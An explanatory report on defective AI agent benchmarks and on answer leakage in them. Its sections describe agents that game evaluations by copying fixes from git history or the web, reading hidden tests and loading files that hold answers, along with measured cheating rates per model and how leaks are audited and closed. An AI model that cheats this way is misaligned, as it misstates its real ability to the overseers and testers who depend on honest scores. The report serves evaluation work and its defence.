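The agent review's categories overlapped with the engineers' in 74% of cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from a library catalogue project, where the task text specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

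An independent auditor of the whole set reported that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because their text was ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. This figure is far less well documented than OpenAI's. It also covers fewer kinds of defect, since it leaves out tasks whose tests check too little, which are broken but still solvable.

### How models scored 80% with 30% of the tasks broken

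The best model scored 80.3%, which would not have been possible if 30% of the tasks were impossible. Part of the explanation is that some of the faulty tasks have tests that check too little, which does not lower scores. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. Leaving these tasks out of the count of impossible ones raises the highest possible score above 70%.

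| | Agent review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Tests check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Other faults, which can block correct work | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Highest possible score if those tasks are impossible | 76.7% | 75.3% |

The two reviews disagree about the total number of faulty tasks but nearly agree on how many can block correct work, and both of those figures are close to the top of the independent auditor's range. By either figure, a model that passed every task except these would score below the best model's 80.3%, so the best model must have passed at least some 26 to 37 tasks whose faults should have stopped it. If it passed 95% of the other tasks, it must have passed about a third of those that can block correct work.

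The model may have guessed the function name the tests expect by studying the surrounding code, as OpenAI concedes some models could have done with get_annotation. Labelling errors could also explain the gap, which would close if 15 to 20% of the tasks in the third row were sound.

A model could also have known the expected answer. In its February tests, OpenAI found signs that models had memorised SWE-Bench Pro tasks, but these were rarer than for SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. There is better evidence that models looked up answers during the run. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June because some models had copied fixes from the projects' commit histories.

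Recalling or copying the original fix especially helps on tasks with over-strict tests, because the fix contains every name and detail that the tests require but the task description omits. An audited list of these tasks is therefore useful even after they are dropped from the score. An agent that passes many of them probably recalled or copied the fixes, and its transcripts on those tasks are a good place to look for evidence. The published totals do not show how much each explanation contributed to the 80.3%.

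### What changed when Terminal-Bench was repaired

The two OpenAI audits estimate how many tasks are faulty but do not measure how repairs would change scores. Buchanan and colleagues repaired faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and ran the agents again.

The benchmark had been checked unusually carefully. According to *Every Benchmark is Broken*, tasks received an average of three hours of human review each, and an adversarial agent tried to cheat on every one. Users still filed more than 50 defect reports within months. Of the 28 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired, 11 had already been corrected in Z.ai's own version, 5 came from other public reports, and 14 were newly identified by the audit, with two tasks counted twice.

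The most common fault, found in 16 of the 28 tasks, was a mismatch between the instructions and the tests. Changed dependencies affected 12 tasks, and environment faults such as tight resource limits affected 8. Some tasks had more than one fault.

Repairing the 28 tasks raised the average pass rate on 17 of them and lowered it on ten. Five tasks account for 63% of all the movement:

| Task | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | What the repair changed |
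|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5% | 80% | Tests |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5% | 67% | Tests |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5% | 69% | Instructions, environment, tests, resource limits |
| sam-cell-seg | 0% | 53% | Instructions, tests |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15% | 67% | Instructions, memory limit |

The two polyglot tasks are the clearest evidence, because only the tests changed. Agents had been producing valid solutions, but the old tests rejected nearly all of them. In the other three tasks, the repair may also have made the work easier by giving agents more information or resources.

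Repairing these five tasks raised the benchmark's overall score by 3.4 points, averaged over the agents, out of a net gain of about 4.2 points from all 28 repairs. A tester with little time would therefore do well to start with tasks that almost every agent fails. Such a task may just be hard, but if it is faulty, repairing it changes the score most.

Individual agents gained up to 12 points on the repaired version, but the order of the 19 agents changed much less. The rank correlation between the old and repaired versions was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no agent moved by more than three places. This is expected when all agents face the same faulty tasks and differ widely in ability. Someone choosing between two neighbours on the leaderboard, or comparing a score with a fixed threshold, could still have reached a different conclusion with the repaired version.

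A mismatch between instructions and tests can be fixed by changing either one. Z.ai edited the instructions to state what the tests check. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because stating what the tests check gives away part of the answer. One exception was query-optimize, where the tests required the database file to remain byte-for-byte identical but the instructions did not mention this. They added this rule to the instructions, and the pass rate then fell from 50% to 43%.

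### Simulated tools that report success without acting

Some agent tests give the agent simulated tools, such as a booking system or a bank account, and grade what the tool calls achieved. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Bhat, Vaghasiya and colleagues, 2026) examines the graders of four families of such benchmarks and reports 92 disagreements between the grader and human experts on 496 tasks. Some of these may be cases where the grader accepted incorrect work rather than rejected correct work.

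The tools can be faulty too. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) checked whether simulated tools work as described. The clearest failure it found is in MedAgentBench, where agents work with a simulated electronic health record. When an agent sends a request to add something to a patient's record, the harness checks the request's format and replies that it was "accepted and executed successfully", but never changes the record. The grader then looks for that reply in the transcript and treats it as evidence that the agent did the job.

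The MedAgentBench paper describes this deliberate simplification, but the agent receives no hint of it. An agent that rereads the record to check its work would find nothing there, and might repeat the request or report a failure. The benchmark's success rates for these tasks, which range from 0% to 71% across 12 models, measure whether the agent sent the right request, not whether it would notice a failed write.

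To look for such faults systematically, Bellibatlu and colleagues turn each tool's description into a contract, a list of conditions that a program can test. The program starts a fresh environment and records its state before and after calling the tool. In tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, one tool adds mobile data and, according to its description, requires an active phone line. The program called the tool on a suspended line. The tool added 40 gigabytes, billed the customer $80 and reported success, because someone had disabled the code that checks the line's status.

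The researchers examined 34 tools in four benchmarks and confirmed seven tool defects, plus MedAgentBench's reliance on the success message. In AgentDojo, a security test for agents that use tools, they checked all 25 tools that change data and found at least five that do not behave as described. One is described as removing an event from the calendar, but it only marks the event as cancelled and leaves it there.

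Running the reference solution would not expose most of these faults, because the reference and the agent call the same defective tool. Both produce the same wrong state, so the grader records a match.

It is much less clear whether the defects changed any published score. On tau2-bench, the graders for 1,135 of the 2,285 telecom tasks read data that the faulty tool could have altered. Yet when the researchers replayed ten reference solutions, five for each of two defects, none triggered either defect. They then built 1,120 test cases that suspend a line, add data and reactivate the line. The grader accepted all of them with the faulty tool and rejected all of them with the repaired one. The defect can therefore reverse a grade, but the study does not report how often agents perform these steps.

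A tool can pass the checker and still be defective, because the checker misses many defects. People found most of the confirmed defects by reading the code, and the checker mainly confirmed them afterwards. When the researchers planted defects, all 25 flags the checker raised were correct, but it also flagged two of five harmless cases designed to look suspicious. It missed 33 of the planted defects. The contract covered 29 of those, but none of the test calls exposed them.

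### Automated auditors

Reading every task closely is slow, so several groups now have language models do the first pass. Two measures of how well these auditors work are recall, the share of known faults they find, and precision, the share of their findings that are real.

Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA) works in two stages. One agent downloads the benchmark and puts each task's instructions, environment files, tests and reference solution into a standard format. A second agent uses command-line tools to inspect these files for faults in the instructions, the environment and the grading. It rates each fault as minor or major, cites the file that supports it and suggests a repair. It sees only the task's files in static mode, and also reads transcripts and test results from earlier runs in trajectory mode.

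Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran ABA's static mode on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. ABA found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. Many of the benchmarks are question sets rather than agent tests. The rate was 20.6% for agent and tool-use benchmarks and 14.1% for coding benchmarks.

They measured accuracy in several ways, and Buchanan and colleagues did the same for the workflow they used to audit Terminal-Bench. BenchGuard, another auditor, comes from *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026). For ABA and BenchGuard, the table uses the strict criterion, which does not count findings that only partly match the fault.

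| Auditor | Compared with | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | 21 faults fixed by Terminal-Bench's maintainers | 67% | 58% |
| ABA | 24 known faults in BixBench, a biology benchmark | 63% | 50% |
| BenchGuard | The same 24 faults | 54% | 39% |
| ABA, static mode | Hand review of 56 major findings | – | 73% |
| ABA, trajectory mode | Hand review of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified | – | 92% |
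| Workflow of Buchanan and colleagues | The 28 tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 71% | 57% |
| Same workflow | Hand review of 34 tasks from other benchmarks | – | 86% |

Comparison with a list of known faults understates precision, because an auditor may find real faults that the list lacks. The hand reviews are a better guide to false alarms. About a quarter of ABA's major findings in static mode failed the strict criterion, although only 9% were entirely wrong. Applying the strict figure to the headline result would reduce the share of tasks with major faults from 25.7% to about 19%. This correction is rough because it ignores faults that ABA missed and tasks with several findings.

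The recall figure for Buchanan and colleagues' workflow is partly circular, because the workflow helped decide which tasks to repair and was then compared with the final list. The 34 tasks from other benchmarks are a more independent test. People reviewed all of them, including those the workflow had passed, and found three faults it had missed: an incorrect reference answer, a grader that gave inconsistent results and a question with two plausible answers.

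Wang and colleagues also report that leaving out the tasks ABA flagged raises average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. On its own, this is weak evidence that the flagged tasks are faulty, because leaving out hard but sound tasks would raise scores too. The risk of flagging such tasks is greater in trajectory mode, where the auditor can see which runs failed. Wang and colleagues tested whether agents' failures explained the extra findings in that mode and concluded that they did not.

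Component-based benchmark auditing (COBA) looks for contradictions between a task's user request, tools and environment, expected answer and scoring rules. It applies fixed rules first, then uses a language model to help. It should suit faults like the one-space test, where each part looks reasonable by itself. *AgentSuite*, which introduces COBA, claims in its summary that the method closely matches expert reviewers, but the summary gives no recall or false-alarm rate to compare with ABA's.

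An auditor can also flag a faulty task for the wrong reason, so *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* counts a detection only if the auditor identifies the actual cause. By that standard, GPT-5.4 found 35 to 60% of the faults in SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Counting every faulty task flagged, whatever the reason given, would have overstated recall by up to 54 points. When GPT-5.4 could use the harness to run its own solution, it tended to attribute failures caused by the benchmark to its own code.

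An auditor with the wrong explanation may also propose the wrong repair, such as loosening a test that was correct. Buchanan and colleagues therefore do not let their agents change the benchmark. The agents draft a repair and attach the evidence, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it.

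## Answers left inside the environment

If an agent can read the answer to a task, its score may be too high, because it can pass by copying even if it cannot do the task. CAISI calls this solution contamination. It also makes the test unrealistic, because a programmer fixing a new bug cannot copy a fix that has not been written yet.

### How answers get into the container

Most software projects record their changes with a program called Git, which stores each change as a commit. To build a SWE-bench task, the benchmark's developers copy a project's repository, meaning its code and all its commits, and go back to a commit from before the fix. This changes the visible files, but the later commits remain in a folder called .git, along with branches and tags, which are named pointers to particular commits. The command git log lists only the commits that led to the current state, but git log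 --all follows every branch and tag, including those that lead to the fix. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, explain that unless someone cleans the copy, its history runs up to the day the copy was made, which can be years after the bug report.

A task's container image can also contain the solution if it includes files left over from checking the reference solution. CAISI cites a case of this that OpenAI described.

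Answers can also leak through the grader's own data. CAISI found that agents had discovered the solution to a Cybench task in an accidentally included configuration file that they could read. An agent needs no hacking skill to find the flag this way. One leaked flag out of 40 adds at most 2.5 points to a Cybench score, but on a hard task it could suggest an ability that the agent lacks. WebArena, a test of web navigation, has a much larger leak, with the reference answers to all 812 tasks stored in plain text in one configuration file. An agent or scaffold that can open that file could, without visiting a page, pass every task that is graded by comparing text.

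Answers can also remain in memory. KernelBench tests how well AI systems write fast programs for graphics processors, and its grader compares each program's output with a reference result. The library function torch.empty reserves a block of memory without clearing it. If the block previously held the reference result, a program can return the correct answer without computing anything.

### The leak in SWE-bench Verified

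In 2025, users of SWE-bench reported that agents were reading fixes from the commit history. In one run on the testing tool pytest, the agent noted that later versions had already fixed the bug and concluded that it should apply the same fix.

Members of the SWE-bench team discussed the leak on the forum Hacker News. One called it "a classic bug" and said the team had wrongly believed that its existing code for removing later history was sufficient. Another said that the team had read many transcripts, but that only recent models seemed to use the shortcut, perhaps because of reward hacking (behaviour that earns a model's training reward without doing what the developers wanted) during their training. The team released new containers without the relevant commits and began building a website where anyone could search the transcripts.

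One team member also said that the leak had affected "a tiny fraction of existing agents in a tiny fraction of their runs". A reader pointed out that the bug report described only a quick preliminary search and that the team had no automatic way to check old transcripts, but still thought the claim was probably right.

CAISI later searched its own transcripts and found some support for the claim. It had run each of several models once on 498 tasks. In some runs Claude Opus 4 looked at later commits, but CAISI found none in which the model looked at the fix for its task. One of those commits changed tests related to the bug, so the agent may have learned something about the expected behaviour. These results cover only a few models, all from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often newer models would use the same leak.

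Fixing the leak meant replacing the container images. Epoch AI describes the build files for SWE-bench's images as nearly identical, with shared scripts handling most of the build. A flaw in the script that prepares the repository therefore affects tasks throughout the benchmark, and correcting the script does not change images that testers have already downloaded.

### IQuest-Coder's corrected score

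IQuestLab, the AI research division of a Beijing hedge fund, released its IQuest-Coder-V1 models on 1 January 2026. It claimed that a model with 40 billion parameters scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which was higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 77.2%. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), IQuestLab had used outdated container images in which the model could still read later commits. IQuestLab repeated the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%, slightly below Claude's. Its *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) gives the corrected figure.

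Outsiders could find the problem because IQuestLab had published its transcripts. By one count, 24.4% of the runs had used git log to look for the answer, but the score fell by only 5.2 points, or 26 of the 500 tasks. If the count is right, about four fifths of those runs would have passed anyway or failed despite the search. The number of suspicious runs is therefore a poor estimate of how much a leak raised the score.

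The drop is also uncertain. If each score comes from one run, and IQuest-Coder's scores vary between runs about as much as those of the agents Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the true effect could be between about 1 and 9 points. The official environment may also have differed from the old one in ways other than its history.

In a Hacker News discussion that January, the SWE-bench maintainer Ofir Press said the team had already fixed the leak, and he told testers to use the latest code and images. IQuestLab's old images still contained the leak. Adams and colleagues report that the published images of another benchmark, SWE-PolyBench, are clean, but that rebuilding them from the benchmark's own code brings the leak back.

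### Poolside's sudden gain on SWE-Bench Pro

A user reported the same flaw in SWE-Bench Pro in 2025. It was still affecting results in May 2026, when Poolside's evaluation team found that a training run of its Laguna M.1 model had gained about 20 points on the benchmark over a weekend. The new score of roughly 64% would have put the model at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. The team became suspicious because none of its other benchmarks showed a similar jump.

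The transcripts showed how the agent got its answers. On a task from Ansible, a tool for configuring computers, it searched every branch and tag for commits that mentioned the function ensure_type. Within three commands, it had found a recent commit that matched the task, remarked that this was exactly what it needed, and displayed the full change.

Adams and colleagues removed all history outside the current branch from the images. Their post doesn't report the same model's score after this fix, so it is unclear how many of the 20 points came from copying. Most of them probably did, since a real improvement in coding should also have shown up elsewhere.

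They found the flaw in Multi-SWE-bench too. SWE-bench Multilingual had a milder form, because its developers had removed the other branches but left tags that could lead to a solution. Poolside sent corrections to the developers of SWE-Bench Pro and Multi-SWE-bench, and to those of Harbor, a widely used harness that has its own versions of both. After the history was pruned, the agent still looked for answers in copies of the projects on the internet, which no repair to the container can remove.

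### Which agents use the leak

Datacurve, a company that sells coding data to AI developers, also found copying from history in models that were already on sale. It reviewed runs on SWE-Bench Pro before releasing its own benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve classed more than 12% of the reviewed runs of both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 as cheating, and that most other models ignored the history.

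AI Engineer's summary of a conference talk on DeepSWE gives higher figures of 25% for Opus 4.6, 18% for Opus 4.7, about 1% for Google's Gemini models and none for OpenAI's GPT models. The summary describes these as attempts to use the history and doesn't give exact denominators. The two sets of figures would agree if the higher ones were shares of passing runs. For an agent that passes half the time, 12% of all runs is about a quarter of the passing runs.

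Results from a different benchmark point against the conclusion that Claude copies and GPT does not. Superconductor, a company that sells a workspace for coding agents, tests agents on ten changes taken from its own code. In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran reports an audit of 339 runs across 38 combinations of model, settings and scaffold. In 49 runs, the agent retrieved the real solution from the local history or GitHub. It reused the code directly in 32 of them and relied on it without copying in the other 17.

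| Models | Runs that retrieved the solution |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 models | 16 |
| Composer 2.5 models | 7 |
| Cursor's automatic model choice | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5, GLM 5.1 and MiniMax M3 | 1 each |

The models did not all have the same number of runs, so these counts are not rates. Rajendhran does give the total for Grok 4.5, where the count was 20 of 30 runs. The GPT models account for a third of the cases, and Claude accounts for only one case. These models are newer and worked on different tasks, and either difference could explain the change. A tester cannot assume that a model will leave an exposed answer alone just because an earlier version did.

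After Superconductor removed the later commits and blocked access to GitHub, Grok 4.5 at its highest setting fell from first to eighth in its ranking, and Composer 2.5 fell from eighth to 16th. With only ten tasks, some movement between reruns is normal, but both agents had used the leak repeatedly. When some agents copy more often than others, a leak changes their order as well as their scores. The faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench, by contrast, affected every agent and moved none by more than three places.

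Datacurve may have made the same mistake. According to Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself*, a secondhand account, it had to retract some DeepSWE scores after its testers exposed the answers to a model in the same way. AI Engineer's summary partly fits this account, since it mentions new safeguards against history leaks in DeepSWE version 1.1.

### Answers supplied by the scaffold

On a public leaderboard, the team that submits an agent usually also provides the scaffold. If the scaffold contains the answers or fetches them, the model can get them even when the container is clean. DebugML's audit *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* found several such cases in 2026 using Meerkat, a method for searching large collections of transcripts. According to Rajendhran's summary, the audit found thousands of cases across all types of cheating, in more than 28 submissions.

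An agent called Pilot read the hidden tests in 415 of its 429 runs on Terminal-Bench 2. Those tests contain the exact file names, formats and values that the grader checks. An agent that has read them can write its solution to match and run the tests any number of times before it stops.

ForgeCode, another agent on the same leaderboard, loaded files that contained answers. Its score fell from 81.8% to about 71.7% when the audit replaced the affected runs. Replacing runs is fairer than counting them all as failures, because ForgeCode would have solved some of those tasks without the files. The drop of about ten points is an estimate of how much the answers raised the score. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than 3 points, and this drop is more than three times that size.

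The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) includes a test based on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), a programming competition. One scaffold for this test looks up solved problems similar to the current one and shows them to the model as examples. This is a standard technique, but the collection of solved problems has to exclude the problem being tested. This scaffold's collection included the test problems, and the scaffold retrieved them.

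### Accident or intent

Pilot's agent read the tests in 97% of its runs. This suggests that the scaffold or its instructions led it there, because an agent that finds the answer by itself may do so in only some runs. This does not prove that the developers meant to cheat. Reading a project's tests is good practice in ordinary programming, and a scaffold designed to find and read them would also read a benchmark's hidden tests if it could reach them.

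ForgeCode's files are harder to explain as a side effect of good practice, because someone or something had to write the answers down. An automatic process could have done this, such as one that saves notes on what worked in earlier attempts at the same tasks. The HAL case looks most like an accident, since forgetting to exclude the current problem is an easy mistake.

A pass that depended on seeing the answer is a false pass whatever the developer intended. Intent matters when deciding whether to trust the same team's other results, and the team's response to the discovery is useful evidence for that decision. One reader on Hacker News gave IQuestLab the benefit of the doubt because it had published the transcripts that exposed the problem. Another replied that looking at a single output would have revealed it. Only about a quarter of the runs had searched the history, so someone checking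 a single output would probably have missed the problem, but ten transcripts chosen at random would have included at least one such run 94% of the time. IQuestLab's later *IQuest-Coder-V1* page links to complete transcripts and evaluation code for the corrected score. Poolside reported its own problem before anyone else did.

It is also unclear how far the agent is at fault, because task texts rarely forbid looking through the history and programmers do so all the time. Adams and colleagues argue that an agent may not have been told what counts as cheating. They added a sentence to the SWE-Bench Pro prompt that forbade copying from other branches, tags or logs and using solutions found online. In early tests, the model that had copied most readily did so less often but did not stop. An agent that copies despite this instruction is breaking a stated rule, so testers can fairly penalise it.

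Training can teach a model to look for leaked answers, even if its developer has never seen the test. If the training containers include the fix and the model is rewarded whenever the tests pass, copying the fix earns the same reward as programming and takes less work. Vaughan (2026) writes in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* that Z.ai's model GLM-5.2 learned during training to read protected files and probe hidden tests. Z.ai added a rule-based filter and a language model that judged suspicious behaviour, but by Vaughan's account the model still exploited leaks on the unmodified SWE-Bench Pro.

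### Auditing an environment for answers

The tester starts the audit inside the container, using the agent's user account, at the point where the agent would begin. The tester lists everything that account can read, including configuration files, environment variables, package caches and any folders shared with the host machine. The list should also cover what the scaffold gives the model, such as instruction files, saved notes and collections of examples. If the grader runs code on the same graphics processor as the agent's program, the tester also has to consider data left in that processor's memory.

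The next step is to search all of this for the answer, using the flag, a distinctive line from the reference solution, and the names of the hidden tests as search terms. An ordinary text search will miss a fix in the commit history, because Git compresses its data. The tester has to use Git's own commands to list every commit that any branch or tag leads to, then look for those made after the starting point. The tester should also try to display the fix by its identifier, because this works even for a commit that no branch or tag leads to, until Git deletes it.

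That is why resetting the repository to an earlier commit, or deleting branches alone, is not enough. Superconductor's clean-up keeps the benchmark branch and the history before the starting commit. It then removes:

- connections to other copies of the repository
- all other branches, tags and temporary pointers
- the log in which Git records where each branch used to point
- every commit that nothing leads to any more

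After this change, Rajendhran found no reference in the transcripts to the merged solution or any later commit. Only two agents tried to fetch more history when they noticed it had been cut off.

A stricter option is to give the agent a new repository with a single commit. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, deletes the .git folder before the agent starts and restores the original for scoring. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes a similar approach, but CAIS's build file moves the old history to a hidden folder in the same container, where an agent that searched the whole disk might still find it. CAIS warns that its fixes may be incomplete and that Harbor's official images may still have the leak.

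Removing all history makes the test less realistic, because programmers use old commits to find out when a bug appeared and why someone wrote the code as they did. Superconductor keeps the earlier history for this reason. Epoch AI also keeps it in its version of *SWE-bench Verified*, deleting only what came after the original bug report. Keeping this history leaves more for the tester to check.

The hidden tests, and any history the grader needs, should enter the container only after the agent has stopped. Some projects work out their version number from Git tags, so removing the tags can break installation or tests. The tester should therefore rerun the reference solution after the clean-up. Otherwise the clean-up may replace false passes with false failures, and the lower score would look like proof that agents had been copying.

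Finally, the tester runs the same agents in the old and new environments and compares the scores. Cursor did this for SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, but its strict version also blocks almost all network access, so the difference in scores combines the effects of changing the history and restricting the network. To isolate the leak's effect, the tester changes only the history and runs each version often enough to distinguish the effect from ordinary variation. A small difference in scores does not show that the leak was harmless, because a later agent may use it even if the tested agents did not.

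## Answers the agent can fetch over the network

After Poolside removed the later commits from its containers, agents looked for the fixes on the internet. On one Django task, an agent tried to copy the project from GitHub and search the copy for commits about the feature it had to fix, but the command failed. When Adams and colleagues blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives, the code host Bitbucket, and package registries.

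### Why the answers are online and the network is open

SWE-bench and similar benchmarks use bugs that developers have already fixed, so the fix is on a public code host and usually in later releases of the software. Cybench uses challenges from past competitions. CAISI notes that competitors or organisers later posted write-ups of many of these challenges, and some write-ups include the flag.

A tester could block access to these pages by disconnecting the container from the internet. Many leave it connected so that agents can install packages, which was the most common use of the internet in CAISI's tests. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and in two runs OpenAI's o3 passed after reading a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix. An agent can get that version from GitHub or by installing the package's latest release and reading the source, so access to a package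 registry alone can be enough to leak the answer.

Some tasks cannot run offline. In Terminal-Bench's extract-moves-from-video, the agent has to download a video from YouTube, and Adams and colleagues cite a run in which GPT-5.4 also searched a speedrunning website for the moves. Internet access can also make a test more realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) turned it on for one set of cyber tests because a capable human attacker would have it.

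### Cursor's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In June 2026, Cursor used an agent it had built to check 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8, run at its "Max" effort setting, for cases where the model had looked up the answer. The auditor saw the task and the transcript, but not whether the run had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix rather than worked it out, according to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*.

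In 57% of all runs, the agent found the merged fix or the corrected file online and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the commit history in the container.

Cursor then ran the benchmark again with the history removed and the network closed, except for a list of package registries. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual:

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro, open | SWE-Bench Pro, closed | Points lost on Pro | Points lost on Multilingual |
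|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | under 1 | under 1 |

Opus 4.8's score fell to 73.0%. It would have fallen to about 32% (37% of 87.1) if every retrieved pass had depended on the retrieval, so roughly three quarters of those passes were on tasks the model could also pass without looking up the fix, whether by ability or from memory. As with IQuest-Coder, the share of runs that looked for the answer overstates the effect on the score.

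Network access can still have a large effect on rankings. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting for SWE-bench Multilingual, and Composer 2.5 ranked ninth among them with the network open and last with it closed.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a coding tool, trains its own models and maintains CursorBench, a private benchmark that the post recommends over tests built from public code. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro of any model in the study, which a company trying to flatter its products would have had little reason to publish. The post gives no error rate for the auditing agent.

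The size of the effect also depends on the prompt. The model tried to look up answers more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping.

### Whether closing the network removed legitimate help

Programmers read documentation and other packages' source code, and an agent with a closed network can do less of this. Some of Opus 4.8's 14.1 points could therefore have come from help that the test should allow.

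The result for Opus 4.6 suggests that this share was small. Its score fell by less than a point on each benchmark, although it lost the same access to documentation. The comparison isn't decisive, because a newer model may make better use of what it reads online. Cursor could test this directly with the runs in which its auditor found no retrieval. If the agent also fails those tasks more often with the network closed, it has lost legitimate help.

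The 73.0% may also be too high because some retrieval may have continued. Package registries stayed open, and Jain does not say whether Cursor hid later releases of the projects under repair. Faulty tasks, however, could make the score too low. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro implied a ceiling of 75 to 77% if every task whose faults can block correct work is impossible. Opus 4.8 scored well above this ceiling with the network open and just below it with the network closed, so some of its passes with the network open were probably on faulty tasks that it could pass only by fetching the fix. With the network closed, it would fail those tasks even if its work was correct.

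A second team found a drop of similar size. Vaughan reports that one leading model lost 21.48 points on SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a version of the benchmark repaired by academics. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which describes a different repair, says that the Verified team also refined 102 tasks, so closing the leaks may not account for the whole drop.

### Scale AI's test of blocking one website

Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) separated the two effects more cleanly in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, though on question-and-answer tests rather than coding tasks. They tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, and two other question sets. They checked whether the agents had retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets.

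The agents found an online dataset containing the answer for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2 to 4% of GPQA questions. In one case, an agent discarded its own wrong answer in favour of the one in the dataset. When the agents repeated the affected questions with Hugging Face blocked, their accuracy fell by about 15%.

That figure applies only to the questions the agents had found a copy of. CAISI's *Background* leaves out this condition and reports that performance fell by about 15%. If the fall was 15 percentage points, it would lower the whole HLE score by only about half a point (15 × 0.034).

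Han and colleagues also ran the agents without search, which lowered HLE and SimpleQA scores far more than blocking Hugging Face did. Perplexity's Deep Research agent scored roughly three times as high on HLE with search as without it. A tester who compared only those two conditions could have mistaken the whole gain for leakage.

Some of it may have been leakage from other websites. When the researchers hid pages published after each benchmark's release, HLE and SimpleQA scores also fell, which suggests that later copies or discussions of the questions had helped. The researchers could not detect these copies directly, because they counted a page as a leak only if it had a Hugging Face address containing the benchmark's name. The results may not extend to other agents. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools could not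 read the site's dataset previews.

### Three audits of Cybench

Estimates of how often agents cheat on the same benchmark can differ by a factor of a hundred. On Cybench, three groups searched transcripts for passes that involved cheating:

| Audit | Cheated passes | Counted as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2025 | 4 | All runs | 0.3% |
| Meerkat, April 2026 | 16 | 464 successful runs | 3.4% |
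| Dreadnode, July 2026 | 78 | 210 successful runs | 37.1% |

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) gives CAISI's figure as a lower bound. The other two figures come from *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode that also summarises the Meerkat audit.

Dreadnode tested 22 models from seven developers on Cybench's 23 medium-difficulty tasks. Each model attempted each task once under each of three prompts, one with no rule about cheating and two that forbade it, for 1,518 runs in total. A language model and a pattern-matching program audited every transcript, and a person settled the disagreements. The researchers excluded 23 runs in which Grok 4.20 had barely acted. The 37.1% comes from the 506 runs without a rule about cheating.

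Part of the gap comes from the different denominators. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes are 15.4% of all its runs. That is still about 50 times CAISI's rate, so most of the gap has other causes.

Dreadnode counted a search for a write-up as cheating even if it returned nothing, so a run in which the agent searched in vain and then found the flag on its own counts as a cheated pass. The Meerkat audit counted only confirmed downloads of write-ups and cases where agents overwrote tests. Kouremetis and colleagues do not say how many of their 78 passes would meet that narrower standard.

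Dreadnode gave every agent a web search tool and two tools for reading pages. In 161 of the 167 Dreadnode runs where an agent cheated without a rule against it, the agent used the web. The agents in CAISI's cases had to fetch pages with command-line and Python tools. It is unclear how many of Meerkat's runs had internet access, and an agent without access cannot cheat this way.

CAISI used all 40 Cybench tasks. In Dreadnode's study, three of the 23 tasks account for a third of all cheating attempts, so the choice of tasks can change the cheating rate considerably.

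CAISI's four cases came from GPT-5 and o3, and it found none in other models. Dreadnode mostly tested newer models, and 21 of 22 cheated at least once when no rule forbade it. However, the more capable models in that group did not cheat more.

Kouremetis and colleagues also suggest that other testers' prompts may already have discouraged cheating. This explanation does not fit CAISI, which says in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its old Cybench prompt did not forbid looking up flags or walkthroughs.

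AISI's cyber tests provide a further comparison, because three of the models are the same. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the share of 475 runs per model in which each one cheated. Its figures, like Dreadnode's below, include failed attempts:

| Model | AISI | Dreadnode, no rule | Dreadnode, standard rule | Dreadnode, severe rule |
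|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

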